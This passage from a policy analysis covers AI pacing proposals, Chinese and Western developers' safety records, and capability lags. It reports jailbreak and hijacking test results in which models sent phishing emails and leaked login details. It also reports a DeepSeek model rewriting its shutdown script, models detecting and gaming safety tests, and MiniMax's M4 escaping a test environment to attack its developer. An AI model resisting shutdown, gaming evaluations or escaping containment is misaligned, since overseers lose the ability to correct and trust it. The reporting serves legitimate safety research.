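2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
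3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreement with authoritarian governments as far as they can, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compares it to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. The other two steps depend on it, because a company has little reason to trust a competitor's promise to slow down if no outsider can see what the competitor is training.

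By November Amodei had turned part of the plan into principles for a US law. The most novel is a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the next one, though it could still sell the model. The rule would slow the process that worries him most, in which each generation of AI builds the next with less and less human involvement. Introducing Fist in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, the economics writer Noah Smith calls limits on this process the biggest question in the pacing debate.

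Slowing down helps only if somebody uses the time. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI development is made safer by progress on safety itself, better evaluation of risk, and restraint, which is the focus of his *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Thomas suggests that researchers could use the time to learn to interpret what happens inside models, outside auditors could practice overseeing companies, and governments could prepare for biological attacks.

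### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI's leaders reached a similar position during the autumn. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making an AI system reliably do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, proposed common measurements, among other measures. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports that Pachocki suggested one such measurement in November, after an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and a report on AI speeding up AI research had alarmed many in the industry.

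Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman built on this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what the models do. They argue that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind.

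They favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers show the model text it has not seen and record the probability p it gave to each token that came next. The average of −ln p is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to 1/3, perplexity falls to 3. A lower score means better prediction, so the limit would be a score that no company could go below until it had met the safety condition.

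Pachocki also published scores for OpenAI's own models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. This supports Amodei's impression that progress has sped up. Measuring results may also detect improvements that a limit on computing power would miss. A reader quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

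*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) is Anthropic's reply to Altman and Brockman, published four days after their post. In it, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, shared Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict text. But he argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable and that companies could easily game it. He also expects a limit to push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as writing code.

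His last objection seems the most serious. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that recent abilities in mathematics and hacking came mostly from expanding this later training. If so, a company could keep its perplexity above the agreed limit and still train a model that is far more dangerous at hacking. OpenAI also measured its loss on its own code, which other companies don't have, so a common limit would need test material that every company could use and none could train on. These are reasons not to use perplexity as the only measure, but it could still be useful alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities.

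The larger gap is in the agreement itself. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

OpenAI's limits would also let rivals catch up while the leader waits, because every company would have to stop at the same level until it could show adequate safeguards. Amodei's waiting period would slow companies without requiring the leader to let the others draw level. The leader would therefore give up more under OpenAI's limits, and it would matter more that a careless developer who reached the limit had to stop there too.

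### The AI Futures Project's alternative

Lifland welcomes many of Amodei's proposals but thinks they would leave far too little time for safety work, which he believes requires many years. He and his colleagues modelled a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, generously assuming that it started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. In the median case, it delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates are very uncertain. Anthropic's own experiment has a waiting period of 14 days, so the delay would be shorter.

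Since the American lead cannot supply those years, Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. It would then go as slowly as it could without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down.

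Amodei and OpenAI would both hold back a model whose safeguards hadn't kept up with its abilities. Lifland supports giving the government the power to do this, but he expects endless disputes over its use because the science of assessing these risks is still poor. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may devote to AI research, because a cap doesn't require anyone to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

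Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are largely the ones he gives for building AI at all, but he also believes developers can build it safely if they choose well. Lifland doubts that, and does not believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help.

Lifland's plan has its own weakness, because a country that slows down alone can't delay itself by more than its lead without being overtaken, however it spreads out the slowdown. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China and both would otherwise progress equally fast. If the United States stops completely while China continues, its lead is gone in six months. If it goes at half speed instead, the lead lasts a year, but by then American AI is again six months behind where it would have been. If both countries go at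 half speed, neither gains on the other, and they can continue for as long as they like.

A pause for talks therefore uses up the lead that Lifland's fallback depends on. If the talks failed after five months, the United States would have one month of lead left and could hardly resume slowly. A short pause with a fixed end would use up less of the lead, but it would probably also be a weaker signal. His plan makes most sense to someone who thinks the danger from uncontrolled AI is great enough to justify risking the lead.

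### "A gift to China"

The arithmetic also explains the most common objection, that slowing down would give China the lead. Axios reports that American labs and officials fear this because Chinese open-weight models are closing the gap. The objection is strong against a long American slowdown that China does not join, but much weaker against a joint one, which both the employees' statement and Lifland's preferred outcome involve.

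Amodei's proposals fall between the two. His second step would slow American companies before China had agreed to anything, but he would keep the export controls in place. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument can justify a delay of a few months, but not one of several years. If the lead is shorter than Amodei believes, it may not justify even a few months.

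People who signed the statement also reply that racing might not produce a winner. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, fears that in an international race to the bottom "we will all lose together". If nobody can control the AI that comes out of the race, a country gives up little by letting its rival build it first. But the rival's accident would still harm everyone. If the United States waits alone, it can prevent an American disaster but not a Chinese one, so this reply is a stronger argument for an agreement than for unilateral restraint.

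How much the United States could slow down without being overtaken also depends on what "slow" means. The temporary slowdown that Ball describes would mainly prevent a sudden acceleration, and progress would still be faster than it is now. China could then overtake the United States only by accelerating sharply itself. The advocates mostly leave open the factual questions of whether China would join an agreement and whether Chinese developers would slow down anyway if they had fewer American advances to learn from.

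### Who should set the pace

David Karpf, who has long studied the public writings of technology executives, objects more to who is proposing these plans than to what the plans aim to do. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. He thinks regulation should change those incentives, and he does not trust the industry to police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The company had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

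A company in that position can gain from rules that keep everyone where they are. In September Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". Coordination appeals to a careful developer because it could slow down without losing customers to a careless one, but it could also mean that a smaller competitor such as Mistral never catches up.

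Supporters often respond by defending their motives. Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the employees' statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that every signatory he knows is sincere. He is probably right about them, but a company can sincerely fear its own technology and still prefer the safety rule that costs it least.

The better reply is that the plans increasingly leave the decision to people outside the companies. The employees addressed their request to the government. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signatories, says that democratic processes should decide the pace and that the public first needs much more information about what companies are training. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a model from being released or used inside the company. A private deal between companies would also be legally risky, because competition law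 restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Some versions leave more to the industry. Hammond proposes a consortium that would share safety practices, pay for independent checks and enforce coordinated delays, with narrow exemptions from competition law. He chose a consortium because he thinks there is little time, and it may well be quicker to set up than a regulator. But a consortium would also put the leading companies in charge of rules that affect their competitors, which is close to what Karpf fears. Open-weight developers would have particular reason to worry if companies that sell closed models wrote the rules. OpenAI has said that it wants the open-source community to help develop the tools for pacing, but the proposals do not yet include a way for it to do so.

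### Is the careless rival an excuse?

Some critics think the leading companies could slow down now and are using their rivals as an excuse. The companies that complain of competitive pressure also create most of it. Hammond says these companies feel trapped in a race with one another and "to a lesser extent" with China. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic don't need DeepSeek's agreement to slow down, because DeepSeek is not the competitor that worries them most.

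In August Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar complaint in a letter to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. He reminded them that their companies had promised to stop development if their models became too dangerous to handle, and told them to keep their word. The passages he quoted contained no exception for what competitors might do.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, went further that August, arguing that it was no longer rational for anyone at a frontier lab to work on making models more capable. He thinks each lab that stops makes it easier for others to stop, so the companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma. He accepts that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the equivalent condition is a hazard above the upper boundary, where a firm does better to pace even if its rival keeps racing. Mowshowitz did not think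 the danger had reached that point but said he had become much less sure.

A company could also take more care without asking others to slow down. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation wrote in August that, as far as he knew, about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers worked on keeping self-improving AI aligned and under control. OpenAI could move more researchers to that work without a treaty. Competition may explain why it had not, since each researcher who moves is one fewer improving the next product, but a company that treats the danger as urgent could be expected to move more of them anyway.

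The companies can reply that acting alone achieves only part of what they want. In Gan's model, a common limit does lower the risk much more than one lab's restraint. This is a good reason to seek an agreement, but it hardly justifies waiting for one before slowing down. Pachocki himself expects voluntary slowdowns to become common before shared standards exist, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed some work on their own by the end of November.

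Competition is the weakest excuse for not slowing down when the delay is short and the main competitors are a few American companies that already say they want to slow down. It becomes a real constraint as the delay grows. If those companies waited for a year or more while Moonshot, Alibaba and Mistral kept going, those three developers would probably reach the frontier, and a limit that did not cover them would then have little effect.

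## How careful these developers are

A joint slowdown is much easier to imagine if Mistral and the Chinese developers already take some care. Critics point out that these companies publish little about safety, that their models readily help with harmful requests, or that they have no rules for holding a model back. A company may deserve only some of these complaints. On all three, Mistral and the Chinese developers have mostly done worse than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but not clearly worse than xAI. Several Chinese companies also showed more restraint in the second half of 2026 than before.

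### What they publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety result to 31 specific models. Only nine, or 1.1% of all the models reviewed, had one by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models.

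These percentages probably make the companies look worse than they are. The total averages about 95 releases per company, so most must be small models or variants, and few developers anywhere write a safety report for each of those. The count also starts in 2021, when such reports were rare in every country. The companies may also have run tests they didn't publish. A fair comparison would count American releases in the same way and look at flagship models separately.

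Even so, nine launches is an average of one per company in more than five years. Results can be missing even for a flagship model. When the US government tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, it noted that Z.ai had reported no results of its own on safeguards, resistance to hijacking or hacking ability. Private testing also does little to ease competitive pressure, because Anthropic can't be reassured by tests it never hears about.

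The broadest comparison of developers is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, outside benchmarks and a survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai returned the survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table gives the overall scores and the results in three of the six areas.

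| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

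Most of the spread in scores is between American companies. Anthropic scores two points higher than xAI, which scores only a third of a point higher than Mistral.

The index favours companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Some of the index's 37 indicators have little to do with how safe a model is, such as whether the company returned the institute's survey. Another indicator is whether a developer stops customers from disabling safeguards by retraining the model. This puts open-weight developers at a disadvantage, because such retraining is nearly impossible to prevent once the weights are public.

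The "current harms" grades depend less on disclosure because they are based largely on outside safety benchmarks and actual incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba score just below OpenAI and Google in this category, and well above Meta and xAI. Alibaba's benchmark results were better than the reviewers had expected. Part of the reason for these two companies' lower overall scores therefore seems to be that they disclose less. The category does not help DeepSeek or Mistral, which both did much worse than the other companies on the benchmarks.

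### How the models behave

The best-known test results come from a September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

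R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI also tested it for hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for a user. R1-0528 was on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow the hidden instructions. In simulated tests, hijacked models sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' login details.

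TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. The models therefore had none of the filters that DeepSeek's own service might add. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are available only through services whose operators can add such protections, which may explain some of the difference. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the American models included gpt-oss, whose weights are also public.

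The announcement was also openly political. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the report showed that "American AI dominates", and CAISI counted how often each model repeated Chinese government narratives, which has little to do with whether it would help a criminal. But a test by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI supports the same conclusion. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that attackers with little skill got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in nearly every attempt, on subjects including hacking, terrorism and biological weapons.

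Researchers found that a publicly known jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model still worked on the new one without any changes. It also worked through a hosted service, where a filter could have blocked it, so publishing the weights doesn't excuse the failure. Either DeepSeek didn't test the new model against this jailbreak, or it did and released the model anyway. This is probably the strongest evidence of carelessness against any of the Chinese developers.

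Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did considerably better. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new attacks. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

The model's refusals were uneven. CAISI gave it 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, and it refused most of them even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits but didn't state a criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

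SaferAI, another safety nonprofit, tested the same model and found that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The first model's lack of refusals is compatible with CAISI's less alarming result if SaferAI's hacking tasks, like CAISI's exploit tasks, had no stated criminal purpose.

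A model that refuses fewer hacking requests can be more useful to defenders. SaferAI worries about how few GLM-5.2 refuses, but Hugging Face's staff used it to investigate the break-in after American models had refused to help. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks people overstate this benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that quickly. The argument for refusing less is weaker still in biology, where few legitimate customers need the most dangerous answers.

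CAISI tested the American models with their filters on and the Chinese models without any, because someone running the weights privately would use them without filters. The comparison is a good guide to what an attacker can get, but it could understate how hard Z.ai tried to prevent misuse if Z.ai runs filters on its own service that CAISI didn't test.

The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot published its weights, and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed all 32 steps of the attack. The network had no active defenders and a planted route in, but the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended organisations if someone gave it initial access. They had switched off the filters on the American models they compared it with to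 measure those models' full ability, so this study doesn't show which company's models refuse more.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, and Moonshot published K3's weights four days later, as planned. Moonshot deliberately reduced the hacking ability of its next model, K3.1 Pro. It clearly took more care with that model, though the assessment may have had nothing to do with the decision.

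Some of the critical testing is Chinese. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script for shutting it down. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the weights run the model without those filters. Researchers have also seen American models resist shutdown in tests, so the result doesn't show that DeepSeek's models are unusually prone to it.

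Tests of what a model does on its own initiative are becoming harder to trust, because the model may realise it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab Neo Research found this awareness in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the rate of test awareness among Chinese models rose from nearly zero to close to the American level within a few months. This awareness casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones, such as DeepSeek's 94%.

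### What Chinese rules cover

Chinese developers must follow rules with no close American equivalent. Before a company offers a generative AI service to the public in China, it generally has to assess the service's security and file the details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. These rules cover public services in China, so they do little to control how people abroad use models they download. Webster, cited in The Next Web, notes that the rules focus on political content and social stability more than on catastrophic misuse in hacking or biology.

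China's rules for frontier models also don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Zhang Linghan, a professor and head of an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, says the rules mainly depend on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Her remarks appear in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

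The same article describes tests by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. In July 2025 CAICT published results for 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four GLM models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". It also reported that one Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to provoke it.

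CAICT kept most of these results anonymous, so they give customers little help in choosing a model and put little public pressure on careless developers. But the American results are harder to dismiss as propaganda because a Chinese government institute found similar weaknesses. In 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for a new round of tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results.

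The Chinese government seems to be paying more attention to the problem. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began building a safety benchmark for large models in July 2026, although the concerns behind it include ordinary faults such as data leaks and false answers. Reuters reported the same month that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*.

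The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were unimpressed by companies that rely on such rules. They thought the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly reflected Chinese regulation, not the companies' own leadership, and one called complete deference to the government "complete passivity". That seems a little harsh, since a hospital is no worse off if a developer tests a model because the law requires it. The more serious problem is that Chinese law mostly doesn't require tests for the worst dangers.

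Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, have tried to fill that gap with a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, now in version 2.0. It sets red lines, meaning levels of danger that developers should not let a model reach. The framework is voluntary, but DeepSeek has now drawn on its categories.

### DeepSeek's risk policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it manages severe risks. It had released open-weight models for years without a public policy of this kind. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. Its definition includes self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

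According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, DeepSeek's staff ask of each risk what the model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether safeguards reduce the danger to an acceptable level. DeepSeek approves its online service and its open weights separately because their safeguards differ, so a model may be safe enough to offer through the company's website but too dangerous to release as open weights.

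The company then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers for each risk, so a model that is mediocre overall can still be in the top tier for hacking.

| Tier | The model's ability in that risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety evaluation |
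| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and approval by the committee |

DeepSeek says that before publishing any weights, it will test the model in all four areas without the filters its online service uses. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that other people could run the model without those filters. The rule is sensible, and Concordia's shutdown test shows how much difference filters can make. But OpenAI tested gpt-oss more severely, by retraining it as a determined attacker might. TechNode and ChinaTechNews don't mention such a step in their accounts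 of DeepSeek's policy.

The tiers are a version of marginal risk and share its main weakness, which is that a model can face fewer checks because a rival has released a more dangerous one. Suppose a single score measured hacking ability, and the best open-weight model scored 50 and the best closed model scored 80. A new DeepSeek model scoring 60 would be in L2, so DeepSeek would have to analyse it against the red lines and get the committee's approval. If Moonshot then published a model scoring 65, the DeepSeek model would drop to L1 and need only the standard evaluation, even though it would be no less dangerous than before.

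The red lines are meant to stay fixed whatever competitors do. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only for models in the upper two tiers, so another lab's careless release could keep a DeepSeek model out of those tiers and exempt it from the analysis. The standard evaluation might still detect the danger if it is strict enough.

ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on experts instead of fixed numerical limits, so its own staff decide how close a model is to a red line and how much margin is enough. DeepSeek promises to state in each model's documentation which risks it evaluated and why it chose to publish. But it doesn't promise to release the full analysis for its most dangerous models, so outsiders might not be able to check its conclusions about them.

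The ethics committee is also internal. It has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it invites outside experts when necessary. DeepSeek requires the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release, which should help. But in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 刘 (2026) doubts that companies will strictly follow such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

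American frameworks have many of the same faults. The Future of Life Institute complains that they rarely contain numerical limits or truly independent audits, and that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's own safety advisers. On paper, DeepSeek's policy is now roughly similar to the American frameworks, with an unusually clear procedure for open weights. DeepSeek's failing grade came six months before the policy, so the part of the grade that concerns policy is out of date. The evidence that its models' safeguards are weak is still current. The policy will be better tested when the company has a popular model ready that falls into L3.

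### MiniMax's restricted model

MiniMax faced a similar decision in the same week, when it launched M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. It restricted some abilities in the public version and said it would offer them separately to a small number of approved research institutions in China. In the Global Times article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, Ma (2026) reports that the company had found M4 could break modern cryptographic schemes that nobody had publicly broken before. M4 could also find serious unknown flaws in widely used software, and combine flaws to escape a closed test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems. MiniMax strengthened those systems as a result.

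These are a company's claims in a state newspaper, and calling a model too powerful to release in full is also good advertising. Sceptics say the same about American companies. But withholding abilities that customers might pay for means giving up possible revenue, and by that measure MiniMax took more care with M4 than Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

How well the restriction works depends on whether MiniMax removed the abilities from the model or only trained it to refuse, because anyone with the weights could probably undo the refusals. The choice of recipients also limits how much M4 helps defenders, since software makers outside China would not get a head start like the one Firefox's developers got from Mythos Preview.

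According to the same article, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have also announced new limits on misuse. If Chinese developers are becoming more careful partly because their models are becoming more dangerous, their record from 2023 to 2025 may be a poor guide to what they will do near the frontier. However, Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, well before its models had such dangerous capabilities.

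### Mistral

There is less evidence about Mistral. US policy directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, but no government appears to have run a comparable series of tests on Mistral's models.

Mistral's early safety record was poor. It released Mistral 7B in 2023 with no moderation mechanism. In May 2025 Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security tools, tested two of Mistral's Pixtral image-and-text models. It reported that they were about 60 times more likely than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce text related to the sexual exploitation of children. Enkrypt benefits commercially from alarming results, but a year later the Future of Life Institute also found that Mistral did poorly on independent safety benchmarks.

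At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Mistral and other developers pledged to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. More than a year after that deadline, the institute found no published framework from Mistral. Z.ai had made the same pledge and hadn't published one by then either, although it has since worked with Concordia AI on a framework for open-weight models. Even xAI, which also signed, has published a framework, though a weak one.

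Mistral also signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. The code asks developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, but they can give it to regulators without publishing it in full. Mistral may therefore have a framework that outsiders can't see, just as a Chinese company may have unpublished test results. Mistral could have mentioned a framework in the institute's survey, but it did not respond.

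The institute's reviewers also thought that Mistral's leaders consistently played down severe risks from AI and sometimes dismissed them. That attitude was easier to defend when Mistral was well behind the frontier than it is now that the company advertises a model that can reproduce real software flaws on request.

Mistral has done more since the index closed. It had outsiders attack Large 4 for three weeks before publishing the weights, and it released Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says Shieldstral performs as well as models seven times its size. A hospital running Large 4 could use it to filter inputs and outputs, which would give the hospital some of the protection that customers of closed models get from the developer, but criminals running their own copies of Large 4 would leave the filter out.

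Mistral now takes more care before a launch than it did in 2023, and its permissive approach to hacking is at least deliberate. But its three weeks of testing would be more reassuring if it had said beforehand what result would make it keep the weights private. DeepSeek has now published a procedure for making that decision, so it seems to have moved ahead of Mistral, at least on paper.

### American developers at their weakest

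Chinese developers look worse when compared only with Anthropic than when compared with the whole American industry. The American company xAI has a safety framework and has done some testing, which puts it ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral in those areas. But the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure for stopping a release when a model crosses one of the company's own thresholds.

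xAI's failing grade for current harms rests on things that have already happened. The reviewers cited reports that people had used its model, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors, and to produce child abuse material on a large scale. Grok is a closed model, so xAI controlled the service and could have filtered the images. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all received better grades in this area. So did Meta, though only just: its D- reflects a poor record on children's safety.

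The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in both Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of these jailbreaks works on many kinds of request. A closed developer has the advantage of being able to fix such faults for every user at once, but this only helps users if it does so.

The best American companies also leave large gaps. According to the Future of Life Institute, none of the nine companies had run controlled trials on its current flagship to measure how much the model helps people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use, so testers could not have caught a dangerous fault before staff began relying on the model.

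Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do much more than the other developers to look for dangerous abilities before a release, and their safeguards have generally been harder to defeat than those of the Chinese models that CAISI tested. It is therefore fair to say that most Chinese or open-weight developers are less careful than these three companies, but this does not describe the difference between DeepSeek and xAI well. A careful American developer could also lose customers to a careless American rival that sells a closed model.

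## How close the rivals are and how much they depend on the leaders

A careless developer puts pressure on a careful one if its models are nearly as good, or if they are good enough and cheap enough to take away customers. By most estimates, the best Chinese open-weight models are three to eight months behind the best American ones. They have won a large share of routine work, at much lower prices. They also get some of their ability from the American models they compete with, which affects how much the leaders would lose by slowing down.

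### How to compute a lag in months

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into a single index. To measure how far open-weight models lag, its researchers find the best open-weight model available on each day of a period, then look back for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and Epoch averages the daily lags over the period.

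Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. That put it between GPT-5, which came out in August 2025 and scored 150.0, and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scored 153.5. K2.6 was therefore roughly five to eight months behind at release, and the lag kept growing until a better open model appeared.

Epoch AI found that open models lagged the frontier by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. But its test is lenient, because it counts an open model as level with an older leading model if there is at least a 5% chance that the open model is better. If the open model must have the higher estimated score, the lag is six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so that gap is about seven months of progress. Much of the disagreement over whether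 rivals are four or seven months behind could therefore come from how the lag is defined.

Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by 7 months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Percentage gaps are less informative because they depend heavily on how hard the tests are. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's annual AI Index, reported a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. ChinaTechNews (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put China's gap with the US at a record low of 6% in June, down from 9% in May. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on a public set of graduate-level science questions and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

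### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and their successors

GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, and Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both recent releases at the time. CAISI found it closer overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December, which put it about six months behind. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a similar result, with GLM-5.2 trailing by four months on short hacking tasks and by nearly seven on long attacks against simulated networks. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

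GLM-5.2 was unusually strong. CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April.

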